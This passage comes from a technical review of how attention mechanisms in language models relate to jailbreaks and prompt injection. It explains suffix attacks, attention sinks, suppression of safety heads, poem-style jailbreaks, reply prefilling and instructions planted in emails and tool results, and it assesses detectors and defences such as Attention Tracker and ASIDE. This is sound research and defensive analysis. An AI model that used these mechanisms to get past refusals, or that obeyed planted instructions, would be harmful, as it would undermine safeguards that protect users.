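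General damage is a concern, though, because removing a model's usual sink can reduce its output to nonsense. A careful judge does not count a garbled reply as a successful jailbreak, so weakening a sink could lower the success rate without restoring any refusals. The increase is harder to explain this way, because damaging a model seldom makes it write more coherent harmful answers unless the damage hits the heads that support refusal, as it did when Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention of safety heads.

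### From sinks to the refusal direction

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens cause disturbances along this direction that add up over successive layers, leaving the residual stream less aligned with it. The accumulation matters because each head writes only a small vector. For example, if the residual stream's component along the refusal direction were 10, subtracting 0.3 at a single layer would not change the outcome, but doing so at 20 layers would subtract 6.

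An ordinary attention sink adds too little to the output to do this. The next table shows how the push towards refusing changes with the score of one added token, for two possible values of that token.

| Added token's score | Its weight | Push if its value is (0, 0) | Push if its value is (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.2% | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 63.6% | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 82.6% | 0.15 | −0.67 |

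Strengthening the token lowers the push in both columns and weakening it raises the push, so changing a sink's strength does not show whether the sink is empty or writes against refusal. Measurements along the refusal direction help more. If the sink tokens were empty, the heads would write shorter vectors and the refusal reading would grow more slowly from layer to layer, but no head would push it down. Disturbances along that direction suggest that suffix sinks carry something, unlike the start marker that Barbero and colleagues examined in Gemma 7B.

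A suffix token could have a short value vector in most heads, where it acts as an ordinary sink, and a longer one in a few heads that write along the refusal direction. An average across heads would then show a typical sink, even if those few heads caused the jailbreak.

### What each measurement can detect

The three groups all describe attention moving to the wrong place, but Ben-Tov and colleagues measure what the suffix contributes, Hu and colleagues measure the weight left on the request, and the sink paper examines the weight on particular suffix tokens. These quantities don't have to change together. The table compares three ways a suffix could weaken the push towards refusing from the head in the worked example. In the first two, the added token has a score of 4. In the third, the suffix gets almost no weight in this head, but earlier heads have used it to change the query at the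 last position to (0, 0, 4, 0).

| Effect of the suffix | Weight on the suffix | Attention rate of the request | Suffix's share of the output | Push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Takes weight, writes nothing | 63.6% | 0.36 | 0% | 0.32 |
| Takes weight, writes against refusing | 63.6% | 0.36 | 199% | −0.32 |
| Changes the query | about 0% | 0.41 | about 0% | 0.19 |

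The attention rate is nearly the same in all three attacks. It detects a loss whatever the cause, which makes it the most sensitive measure but also the least specific. The weight on the suffix identifies the first two attacks but doesn't distinguish between them. Only the suffix's share of the output identifies the attack in which the suffix has replaced what the head writes, and it would not detect the other two.

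A high dominance score at the template tokens is therefore more informative about mechanism than a low attention rate. But a low score in one layer would not rule out an effect from the suffix, which may have acted in an earlier layer and left only a changed query. Ben-Tov and colleagues report the correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, late enough that much could have happened in earlier layers.

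The knockout and patching experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether hijacking causes jailbreaks, because they measure how the model's reply changes when activity inside it is altered. The sink experiments provide the next strongest evidence, since they also intervene in the model, but weakening a sink can harm its output in other ways. The attention rates and the correlation with universality are consistent with a causal role but would be weak support for one on their own. The experiments have also received different degrees of scrutiny, since Ben-Tov and colleagues published theirs in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* and Hu and colleagues released theirs as a preprint.

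The knockout does not show whether a suffix token matters because it takes attention weight from other tokens or because of the vector it writes, since blocking its link to a template token removes both effects. In the worked head, the knockout restores a push of 0.88 whether the added token wrote nothing or wrote against refusal. Patching has the same limit, because the copied activity reflects both effects.

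A finer intervention could separate the effect of what the suffix writes from the effect of the attention weight it takes from the request and the safety instruction. A researcher could leave all the attention weights unchanged and set only the suffix tokens' values to zero at the template positions. If the model went back to refusing, the jailbreak must have depended on what the suffix wrote. If it kept complying, the loss of weight was enough. In the worked head, this intervention changes the push from −0.32 to 0.32, which would restore a refusal only if 0.32 is enough for the later layers to act on.

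## What loss of attention does not explain

Yin and colleagues found that when a jailbreak makes a model comply with a harmful request, much of the sign that the model recognised the harm survives. Little of it should survive if the jailbreak worked only by drawing attention away from the request. Other researchers trace some jailbreaks to a competing tendency to continue text, or to wording that safety training did not cover. There is also an older dispute about whether attention weights can explain a model's behaviour at all.

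### Harm signals that survive an attack

Yin and colleagues tried about 10,000 jailbreaks on each of two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. The attacks included GCG suffixes, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaks and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. They kept only the pairs of plain and attacked requests where the model refused the first and complied with the second, which left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. They then measured how strongly each attention head in the early and middle layers pushed towards refusing at the end of the user's input. An attack can change anything the model computes at that position, so a harm signal found there has survived the attack.

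Some heads gave clearly different readings on harmful and harmless requests. Yin and colleagues sorted these heads by what happened to their readings when an attack succeeded.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, little changed by attacks | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |

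Attacks therefore weakened only 21 of the 118 harm-sensitive heads in Llama 3 and 20 of the 82 in Llama 2. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while most of the strengthened ones were in the middle layers. The exact counts mean little because they depend on the cutoff for how far a head's readings must shift to be classed as changed. In Llama 3, a slightly stricter cutoff gives 7 weakened heads and a slightly looser one gives 45.

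Only part of the signal in the middle layers survived. In Llama 2, the average size of the heads' readings there was 0.397 on refused requests and 0.222 under successful attacks, so 56% remained. In Llama 3, 72% remained. This average ignores sign, so it counts a push against refusing as much as a push towards it. There is also no figure for harmless requests to show how much of the remaining activity is related to harm. Better evidence that the remaining activity is related to harm comes from a detector that reads the models' internal activity and catches many attacks that succeed against the models.

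How much of a model's harmfulness and refusal signals survives a jailbreak depends on the attack. *HARC* (2026) measures a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction separately while a model reads three kinds of jailbreak. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, weakened both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its reply, but by then it was already complying. Zhao and colleagues also found jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

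Writing the start of the model's reply separates recognition of harm from refusal even more sharply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), this cut a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier trained to detect harm from the model's internal activity gave the requests the model now answered an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused and 0.055 for harmless ones. The supplied opening cannot change any reading taken before it, because the causal mask stops earlier tokens from attending to later ones. The classifier scored 0.97 on harmful requests written in the style of AdvBench but only 0.49 on those phrased differently, so a high score may partly reflect familiar wording.

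### Suppressing heads without moving attention

To test whether the weakened heads matter, Yin and colleagues suppressed them while the models processed harmful requests with no attack. They subtracted part of the vector that pushes towards refusal from each head's output and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | No change | 8 heads suppressed | All weakened heads suppressed | Same number of random heads |
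|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% (21 heads) | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% (20 heads) | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | about 6% | about 7% | about 98% (62 heads) | not reported |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, suppressing 8 heads did almost nothing, and suppressing about 40 reached 97%. These figures are rough because they come from 50 requests, and the researchers found only 40 successful attacks to identify the heads from.

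The experiment shows that suppressing a small set of heads is enough to make these models comply. But it changed the heads' outputs without changing their attention weights, so it does not by itself support the hijacking claim. In the worked head, subtracting 1 from the first entry of the output changes its push from 0.88 towards refusing to 0.12 against it, while the safety instruction keeps 64.4% of the attention weight. A real attack might produce the same output with or without taking attention from the instruction, and Yin and colleagues note that attacks may not rely only on suppressing these heads.

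Disturbing randomly chosen heads does not have this effect. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same early layers as the weakened heads, because a change in an early layer can spread through more later layers. Yin and colleagues do not specify which layers their random heads came from.

They also do not explain how they judged success, and some of the replies they print are hard to classify. When asked how to evade a laboratory's screening tools, Llama 3 with four heads suppressed offered a guide to using them, which might count as compliance even though it answers a harmless question. Llama 2 declined to write a fraudulent email and then started writing it, which a phrase matcher would probably count as a refusal.

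Yin and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the weakening in real attacks. For each head, they calculated:

contribution of a token = attention weight × (push from its value − average push on harmless requests) / spread on harmless requests

The words of the harmful request contributed about equally to the weakened heads and the strengthened ones. The difference between the two groups came from the text added by the attack, which typically contributed about −1.5 to the weakened heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones.

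This formula does not separate the two ways added text can weaken a head. Suppose the worked head's average push on harmless requests is 0.5 and the spread is 0.2. An added token with 63.6% of the weight and a value of zero then scores 0.636 × (0 − 0.5) / 0.2, or about −1.6. This is close to the score Yin and colleagues found, even though the token writes nothing. A token that writes against refusal would also get a negative score.

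In one first-layer head of Llama 2 that they plot in more detail, most readings were around 0.3 on plain harmful requests and around −0.2 under attack. The softmax formula for added tokens nearly holds in the first layer, so a loss of attention alone could have shrunk the head's push toward refusal but not reversed it. The change of sign therefore suggests that the attack text pushed against refusal through this head. Changes in position, and attacks that reword the request, could also have contributed.

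### Redirecting heads and removing them

An attack that only stopped safety heads from attending to the system prompt should do no more damage than removing those heads, since a removed head outputs nothing. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports the opposite for small models from Mistral, Meta and Google. Redirecting attention away from the system prompt undid the refusal in 36%, 30% and 1% of cases respectively, while removing the heads that attended to it most undid almost none.

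Two identical copies of the worked head together push towards refusal with a strength of 1.76. Removing one head leaves 0.88. Redirecting one head's attention to an added token with a score of 4 and a value of zero leaves 1.20, while redirecting it to a token with a score of 5 and a value of (−1, 0) leaves 0.21. In this example, redirecting a head weakens the push towards refusal more than removing it only when the redirected head writes something that works against refusal.

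Srivastava and Panda interpret their result similarly, suggesting that other parts of the model make up for a missing head but cannot detect when a working head attends to the wrong tokens. Their result resembles the finding of Zhou and colleagues that flattening a head's attention damages safety far more than shrinking its values. If Srivastava and Panda's interpretation holds, lost attention matters less than what the heads output instead.

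The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. The removal test covered at most 20 heads and used 50 requests, while the redirection used 200 requests and targeted whole layers, including many heads that the removal test left alone. Redirecting attention in hundreds of heads might do more damage than removing 20, even if none of the redirected heads writes anything harmful.

Srivastava and Panda ranked the heads by how much attention weight each head gave to the system prompt. A head can give the prompt a large weight without copying much from it, so some of the removed heads may have done little for refusal. They also ranked the heads on the same 200 requests they used to test the attack, and they call a repeat with separate requests their highest priority. They removed heads only by setting their outputs to zero, and replacing each output with the head's average output, or with its output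 from another run, might have produced a different result.

They judged refusal by searching for set phrases. This can inflate their success rate, though they argue otherwise, because phrase matching also counts incoherent replies as compliance. Refusal rates are also a poor guide to harm. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), models refused at nearly the same rate under two sets of prompts (23.6% and 23.7%), but gave harmful help 50.5% of the time under the first and 65.8% under the second.

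The study also reports no control with arbitrary tokens. Its only random control removed randomly chosen heads. Random tokens might also have eliminated some of the refusals, through ordinary dilution or because meaningless text can disrupt a model's behavior in other ways.

A second useful control would be to delete the system prompt. Many chat models refuse plainly harmful requests without one, so losing attention to it should not be enough to make them comply. The attention measurements support this. In the targeted layers of Google's model, the attention weight on the system prompt fell by an average of 46%, but the model still refused nearly every request. In the other two models it fell by 76% and 60%, yet the attack failed on most requests.

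### A drive to continue the text

Another explanation starts with pretraining, which teaches a model to continue whatever text it is given. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* that safety training adds a competing tendency to refuse, and that some jailbreaks succeed by strengthening the tendency to continue.

One experiment compared two versions of a prompt, each containing a harmful request and a phrase inviting the model to continue. In one version, the phrase was inside the user's turn, and the model normally refused. In the other, the phrase came after the marker that ends the user's turn, which in effect made it the start of the model's reply. This change sharply increased compliance in both models tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

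Deng and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by copying one head's activity at a time between the two kinds of run and measuring how the predicted next token changed. As written, their formula gives the highest score to heads that make no difference, so either the formula or their description of which run they altered must be wrong. The later experiments are more informative because they test the chosen heads directly.

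One such experiment set the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one at a time, in the jailbroken version. Removing some of them made the jailbreak succeed more often, and Deng and colleagues call these safety heads. Removing others made it succeed less often, and they call these continuation heads. They then did the opposite, multiplying the heads' outputs by five. In Llama 2, the success rates on three collections of harmful requests were:

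| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads unchanged | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads strengthened | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads strengthened | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The safety heads seem to help recognise harm in Llama 2 and to carry out the refusal in Qwen. Deng and colleagues tested whether each model recognises harm by having it accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. In Llama 2, removing the safety heads' output cut the share of harmful requests the model recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing the output made no difference, but multiplying it by five cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused requests that the test required it to accept. This fits the separation between recognising harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found.

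The changes in success are large, and GPT-4 judged the replies by whether they gave harmful help. But the models wrote at most 32 tokens, so replies that would have turned into refusals later may have counted as successes. Multiplying a head's output by five also takes it well outside its normal range. The name "continuation heads" is based on their effect on harmful replies. Evidence that they also help a model extend ordinary text would support the idea of a general drive.

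Deng and colleagues count adversarial suffixes among the attacks that exploit continuation, but acknowledge that they have not tested any. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout, stopping the template tokens from attending to the suffix restored most refusals. This result fits both hijacking and continuation, because the suffix could also be what activates the continuation heads, in which case blocking it would silence them too. A test to separate the two accounts would weaken the continuation heads and leave every attention link to the suffix in place. If the suffix still worked, continuation could not be the main reason for its success. If it stopped working, the continuation heads might still be the ones that the suffix hijacks, and the two accounts would then describe the same mechanism.

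Loss of attention explains little of Deng and colleagues' jailbreak. The two versions contain the same words, and the phrase that moves is a small part of the text. Moving it changes which tokens the model treats as its own reply and puts new tokens between the closing template tokens and the point where the model starts writing, much as happens when someone else writes the opening of the reply.

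### Jailbreaks in figurative language

Some jailbreaks restate the whole request in another style instead of adding a suffix. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,197 harmful requests in prose with 1,200 poems based on them. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, gave unsafe replies to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the poems. Three other language models judged the replies, and people checked the results.

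To find out why the poems work, Sorokoletova and colleagues removed one poetic device at a time from some of them and added it to matching prose. On average, this changed whether the reply was safe in only about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe replies into safe ones, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 safe replies into unsafe ones. But in those 7 cases, the rhymes had required replacing explicit words with softer synonyms, which seems to have mattered more than the rhyme. They conclude that the poems work through an accumulation of unusual style and indirect vocabulary, not through any single device.

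They then tested whether attention weights can predict when a jailbreak will succeed. They recorded the weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each reply and reduced them to 72 numbers. Each number was the average weight on one type of prompt token, such as figurative or harmful words, in one group of layers and during one part of the reply. A simple classifier used these numbers to tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe replies reached only 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for poems. More flexible classifiers did no better at predicting safety.

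Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises poetry easily, and that the computations that matter for safety are probably not concentrated in attention. The evidence for the second point is thin. For each token and layer, they kept only the largest weight that any head gave, which hides the behaviour of the few heads that matter for refusal. They also used weights instead of contributions, and the two can differ greatly. Finally, they recorded the weights during the replies themselves, and a refusal is a very different text from a set of instructions. If the 72 numbers they recorded hardly differ between the two kinds of reply, the summary may be too coarse.

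Length may also explain the near-perfect result for style. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, which by itself tends to lower the average attention weight per token. A classifier could separate many of the poems from the prose by this difference alone. The study covers one model and did not test whether altering its attention changes the replies.

Figurative jailbreaks remain a problem for the claim that jailbreaks in general work by hijacking attention, because the harmful request and the distracting text are the same words. The model could attend to all of them and still miss the harm because safety training rarely paired such wording with a refusal. *HARC* found something similar for CodeAttack, where neither the harmfulness signal nor the refusal signal was strong. A safety head that detects no harm in a poem will not push towards refusal, however much it attends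 to the poem.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

Since at least 2019, researchers have disputed what attention weights show. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered to a model. Jain and Wallace also constructed very different sets of weights that led to the same predictions. If several sets lead to the same prediction, the one the model happens to use cannot be the reason for it.

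The worked head shows how this can happen. The safety instruction and the request have weights of 64.4% and 23.7%, but both have the value (1, 0), so swapping their weights leaves the head's output unchanged. A chart of the original weights would suggest that the head pushes towards refusing mainly because of the system prompt, while a chart of the swapped weights would suggest that it does so mainly because of the user's words.

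*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a related result by Serrano and Smith, also from 2019. Removing the tokens with the largest weights often had little effect on a model's predictions, while removing tokens with small weights sometimes ruined the predictions. This is consistent with some heavily attended tokens carrying little information, as attention sinks do.

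Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, they showed that attention does have explanatory content when the alternative weights have to resemble ones a model would realistically produce. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relays a second objection to Jain and Wallace, that an explanation need not be the only one possible. Attention weights may be one valid explanation of a prediction even if other weights would have given the same result.

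The 2019 studies bear only indirectly on chat models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this research mostly used encoder models, which read a whole text at once, to classify texts. A chat model writes its answer one token at a time through many layers and heads, which makes its attention weights harder to interpret.

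For jailbreaks, the dispute weakens evidence from attention maps, such as Hu and colleagues' finding that the request receives less attention during an attack, because different weights might have led to the same reply. It hardly affects Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout, because Jain and Wallace argue that different weights can leave a prediction unchanged, and the knockout changed most of the replies.

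The same caution applies to evidence against hijacking. Attention weights only weakly predicted the safety of Qwen's replies to poems, but if weights are an unreliable guide to what drives a model, this is also weak evidence that attention played no part. A more informative test would be a knockout on the poems, blocking the closing template tokens from attending to the figurative words to see whether refusals return. But those words also carry the request, so refusals might fail to return only because the model can no longer read it.

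## Instructions planted in documents and tool results

In a prompt injection, the user's or the developer's instruction loses attention. An instruction to forward the user's contacts, planted in an email, often triggers no refusal, so it only has to influence the assistant's reply more than the user's request does.

### Competing on equal terms

Each attention head applies its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to every token, and the attention score, q · k / √d_k, has no term for the token's source. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a standard model also has only one starting vector for each entry in its vocabulary. The word "forward" therefore starts with the same vector in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. Apart from any effect of position, each first-layer head also gives it the same key and value in both places.

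Suppose the head from the worked example collects instructions, and the token with a score of 3 belongs to the user's request. If a word planted in the email has the same key, it also scores 3. The user's word then drops from 64.4% of the weight to 39.2%, and the planted word gets 39.2% too. Ordinary sentences can draw attention away from the user's request in this way because their keys resemble those the head already matches, whereas adversarial suffixes usually come from an automated search.

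Like a suffix, planted text normally comes after the user's request, so it can change only the information that later positions receive. Heads can copy information from the markers around a tool result into the tokens inside it, so from the second layer on, a model can learn to give those tokens different keys, but the architecture does not enforce this.

### Heads that shift to the planted instruction

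Hung, Ko and colleagues (*Attention Tracker*, 2024) measured this competition at the last token of the input. For each head, they added up the attention weight on the original instruction, with and without a planted instruction in the data that followed. In Llama 3 8B, some heads in the early and middle layers gave the original instruction much less weight when the data contained a planted one, and the weight moved to the planted text. They call this the distraction effect. They also compared several phrasings of an injection, and the more successful ones left less total weight on the original instruction.

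Most heads do not show the effect clearly, so Hung and colleagues looked for the few that do. They asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, and made an attacked version of each by adding a plain request to ignore the instruction and say something else. They kept a head only if it passed this test:

mean weight without attack − 4 × spread > mean weight under attack + 4 × spread

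The weight is the head's total weight on the original instruction, and the spread is the standard deviation in each condition. A head that averages 0.60 without an attack and 0.20 under attack passes if both spreads are 0.04, because 0.44 is more than 0.36. It fails if both spreads are 0.06. In Llama 3 8B, about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed.

The detector averages the weight that these heads give to the instruction, which Hung and colleagues call the focus score, and flags an input if the score is too low. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a lower focus score than a randomly chosen clean input. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Using too many or too few heads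 made detection worse. On the second benchmark, the AUROC for Llama 3 was 0.82 with every head included and 0.87 with only 0.1% of heads.

These scores show that a few heads respond reliably to a second instruction, but not that the lost attention weight makes the model obey it. The benchmarks label whether an input contains an injection, so the detector can be right about an injection that the model ignores. The link between lost weight and successful phrasings is more relevant evidence, but it is a correlation across a handful of phrasings.

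### Longer inputs and tool results

Hung and colleagues claim that the same heads work for any kind of data. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this claim on the same five models with material closer to what an assistant reads when it uses tools. They used emails from a hacking competition (LLMail-Inject), short tool results (InjecAgent) and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out multi-step tasks such as banking while reading tool results that may contain planted instructions. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored their work.

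They also built a second detector that uses every head. It gives each head a weight, apart from a small smoothing term, of:

head's weight = (mean focus under attack − mean focus without attack) / sum of the two variances

The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector on GPT-4's random sentences, and "matched" means they used other examples from the same test set.

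| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | All heads, synthetic | All heads, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker performed as well as it originally had on short prompts, but did little better than guessing on AgentDojo. Its scores there ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B, but the sample had only 51 cases, so the figures for individual models are unreliable.

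Kawasaki and Lee suspect that the length and structure of the tool results are the cause. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data barely lowered the focus score, but the AgentDojo inputs are much longer than short prompts, and both findings are consistent with the softmax formula. Take a head in which the instruction has a score of 3 and each ordinary word of data has a score of −4. With 100 words of data, the instruction holds 92% of the weight, and a planted token with a score of 2 cuts this to 69%. With 2,000 words, the instruction holds 35% without the planted token and 31% with it, a difference of only 4 points. A long harmless document (35%) therefore looks more suspicious than a short attacked one (69%).

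The calculation ignores any weight outside the instruction and the data. According to Kawasaki and Lee, so does the code that Hung and colleagues released. The published formula uses the raw weight on the instruction, but the code divides it by the combined weight on the instruction and the data. The difference matters when an attention sink takes most of the weight. If the sink has 85%, the instruction 10% and the data 5%, the published formula gives 0.10 and the code gives 0.67.

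Length does not explain everything, since the all-heads detector reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after fitting on similar cases. In Qwen2-1.5B, nearly all heads reduced their focus on the instruction under attack in the short prompts and the emails, consistent with the distraction effect. On AgentDojo, the focus rose under attack in 41.7% of heads. Attention Tracker discards all such heads, while the all-heads detector can use them. About a quarter of the AgentDojo heads did not keep a stable sign when the researchers resampled the data, so the result for any single head is weak evidence. Still, the distraction effect seems to describe short inputs better than the long tool results that assistants handle in practice.

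### Blocking attention to planted text

A researcher has to intervene to test whether attention to planted text causes the model to obey it. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, on 90 AgentDojo cases. The planted instruction succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. The researchers recorded the last token's attention weights in 16 layers. Successful injections received more weight than failed ones, mainly in a few heads in layers 31 to 47.

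They then used attention knockout on the 28 successful injections, preventing the last token from attending to the planted text while the model wrote its reply. Blocking this attention in five layers between 31 and 47 stopped the model from taking the planted action in 9 of the 28 cases (32%). Blocking it in seven early layers worked in 4 cases (14%), and blocking it in four late layers worked in 3 (11%).

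In this sample, attention to the planted text in the middle and later layers was part of the cause. The gap between 9 and 4 is only five cases, and if the two sets of layers had the same effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five, treating the two results as independent. Chen and colleagues also picked the five layers because they showed the largest difference in attention between successes and failures, which favours them in the comparison. But the early block reversed fewer injections even though it covered more layers.

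Nineteen of the 28 successful attacks still worked after the block, but that is only weak evidence that attention was unimportant in those cases. Chen and colleagues cut one kind of link in five layers. The last token could still attend to the planted text in other layers, or pick up its content from tokens that came after the planted text, so the experiment locates only some of the influence.

In a second intervention, Chen and colleagues changed the strength of attention incrementally by adding a constant to the planted text's attention scores in the same five layers. They lowered the scores in the successful cases and raised them in the failed ones.

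| Size of the change in score | Successes reversed when lowered | Failures turned into successes when raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 28 | 5 of 32 |
| 2 | 2 of 28 | 7 of 32 |
| 5 | 6 of 28 | 8 of 32 |
| 10 | 10 of 28 | 15 of 32 |

The steady increase in both columns is better evidence than the knockout alone, because the text stays the same and only the attention to it changes. But raising a token's score by 10 multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by about 22,000, so the planted text would take nearly all the weight in those layers. Even so, the model did not carry out the planted instruction in 17 of the 32 cases, so high attention to the planted text in these layers was not enough by itself.

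Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold: once the planted text receives enough attention, the model switches from ignoring it to following it. They found that the model's next-token predictions were confident in both successes and failures and uncertain in the partial cases. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would any process that ends in a clear choice between two actions.

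Chen and colleagues also argue that where the model attends determines the outcome, and that the vectors hardly differ. The average vectors of successes and failures at the last position had a cosine similarity above 0.95. But a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and a small difference can matter if it lies along a direction that later layers use, such as the refusal direction. The study covers one model, and they leave open whether other architectures behave the same way.

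### How a model infers who is speaking

A model could protect the user's instruction if its vectors reliably recorded which tokens came from the user. Ye and colleagues measured this with role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the residual stream which role the model assigns to a token. They trained the probes on identical web text placed inside different role markers, such as those for user messages and tool results, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

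Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the style of the text affected the results far more than the markers did. With the correct markers, the probes gave the model's written-out reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In the last case, the probes gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

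The same happened with text written like a user's message but placed inside tool markers, as in an ordinary prompt injection. The probes rated it mainly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate was 2% in the group where the model confused the roles least and 70% in the group where it confused them most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify the speaker by how the text sounds. This would explain how a planted sentence could match the queries of heads that attend to the user's instructions, although a probe of the residual stream does not show which heads use the information.

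*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could tell instructions from data in earlier layers of Qwen models than those where changing the vectors along a role direction strongly affected which tool the model chose. On AgentDojo, the researchers edited the model's activity using the difference between runs in which the model followed the planted text and runs in which it resisted. The edits reduced successful injections when applied to the planted text or just before the model acted, but had little effect at random positions. They also transferred poorly between the channels through which planted text arrived. Accurately classifying a token's role therefore does not show researchers where an edit will protect the model.

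### Marking data in the embeddings

If a model infers roles from the style of the text, its developers can mark the roles in a way that style cannot imitate. ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues, adds such a mark before the first layer. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of entries (a, b) into (−b, a), so it adds no parameters. Unlike rotary position embeddings, it does not depend on the token's position.

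If a token's key in the worked head is its starting vector, the rotation changes the planted word's key from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 0, 0), and its score falls from 3 to 1. Its share of the attention weight drops from 39.2% to 8.0%, and the user's word rises to 59.2%. In a real model, the rotation would not automatically lower a planted token's score, so the model has to learn what the rotation means through further training.

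The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate. An email program can mark the body of every message as data, and nothing written in the message can change that. The scheme suits applications in which a text's source determines its role. Zverev and colleagues leave general chat assistants, where the role would have to be inferred, to later work.

The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction-following examples, with no examples of attacks. The comparison models received the same training, along with special markers and a written explanation of which text was data. To measure separation, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction when it was among the instructions but not when it was in the data. The rotation raised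 this score by 12.3 points in Llama 2 7B and 44.1 points in Mistral 7B, with the other models in between. It had little effect on how well the models did their tasks.

It also reduced successful injections on four tests that plant instructions in data. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Test | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
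| StruQ, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the second StruQ set, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B, which fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, and Mistral 7B, which fell from 24.3% to 10.8%. The other four models changed by 5 points or less, and Llama 2 7B got worse. Results for the standard version of Qwen3 8B also varied widely between training runs, so the size of its improvement is hard to estimate.

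An older method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each data token instead of rotating it, and did not consistently improve the separation of instructions from data. A classifier could tell the two apart perfectly at the start of an ISE model, but in later layers its accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard model. With rotation, the distinction stayed clear throughout the model.

Zverev and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the effect of the rotation and found a direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a token belongs to an instruction. In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in planted instructions activated it, compared with 15% in the model with rotation. When they reran the rotated model with unrotated vectors for the planted tokens, it carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. This shows that the rotation itself provides much of the protection,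 but it does not separate the effect of lower attention weights from the effect of changes in what the planted tokens write.

The rotation was less effective when users themselves tried to override the developer's instructions. The attack success rate fell by about 9 points on two tests and 2.7 on a third, and did not change on a fourth. All the experiments used a single exchange, so they do not cover an assistant that reads one tool result after another and writes replies that mix the user's request with material from the data.

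## Defences that read or change attention

ASIDE's rotation of data tokens works only after further training, but other defences leave a model's trained weights unchanged. Some change the model's attention while it runs, while others read its internal activity, or a second model's, to flag inputs that look like attacks.

### Scaling down the largest contributions

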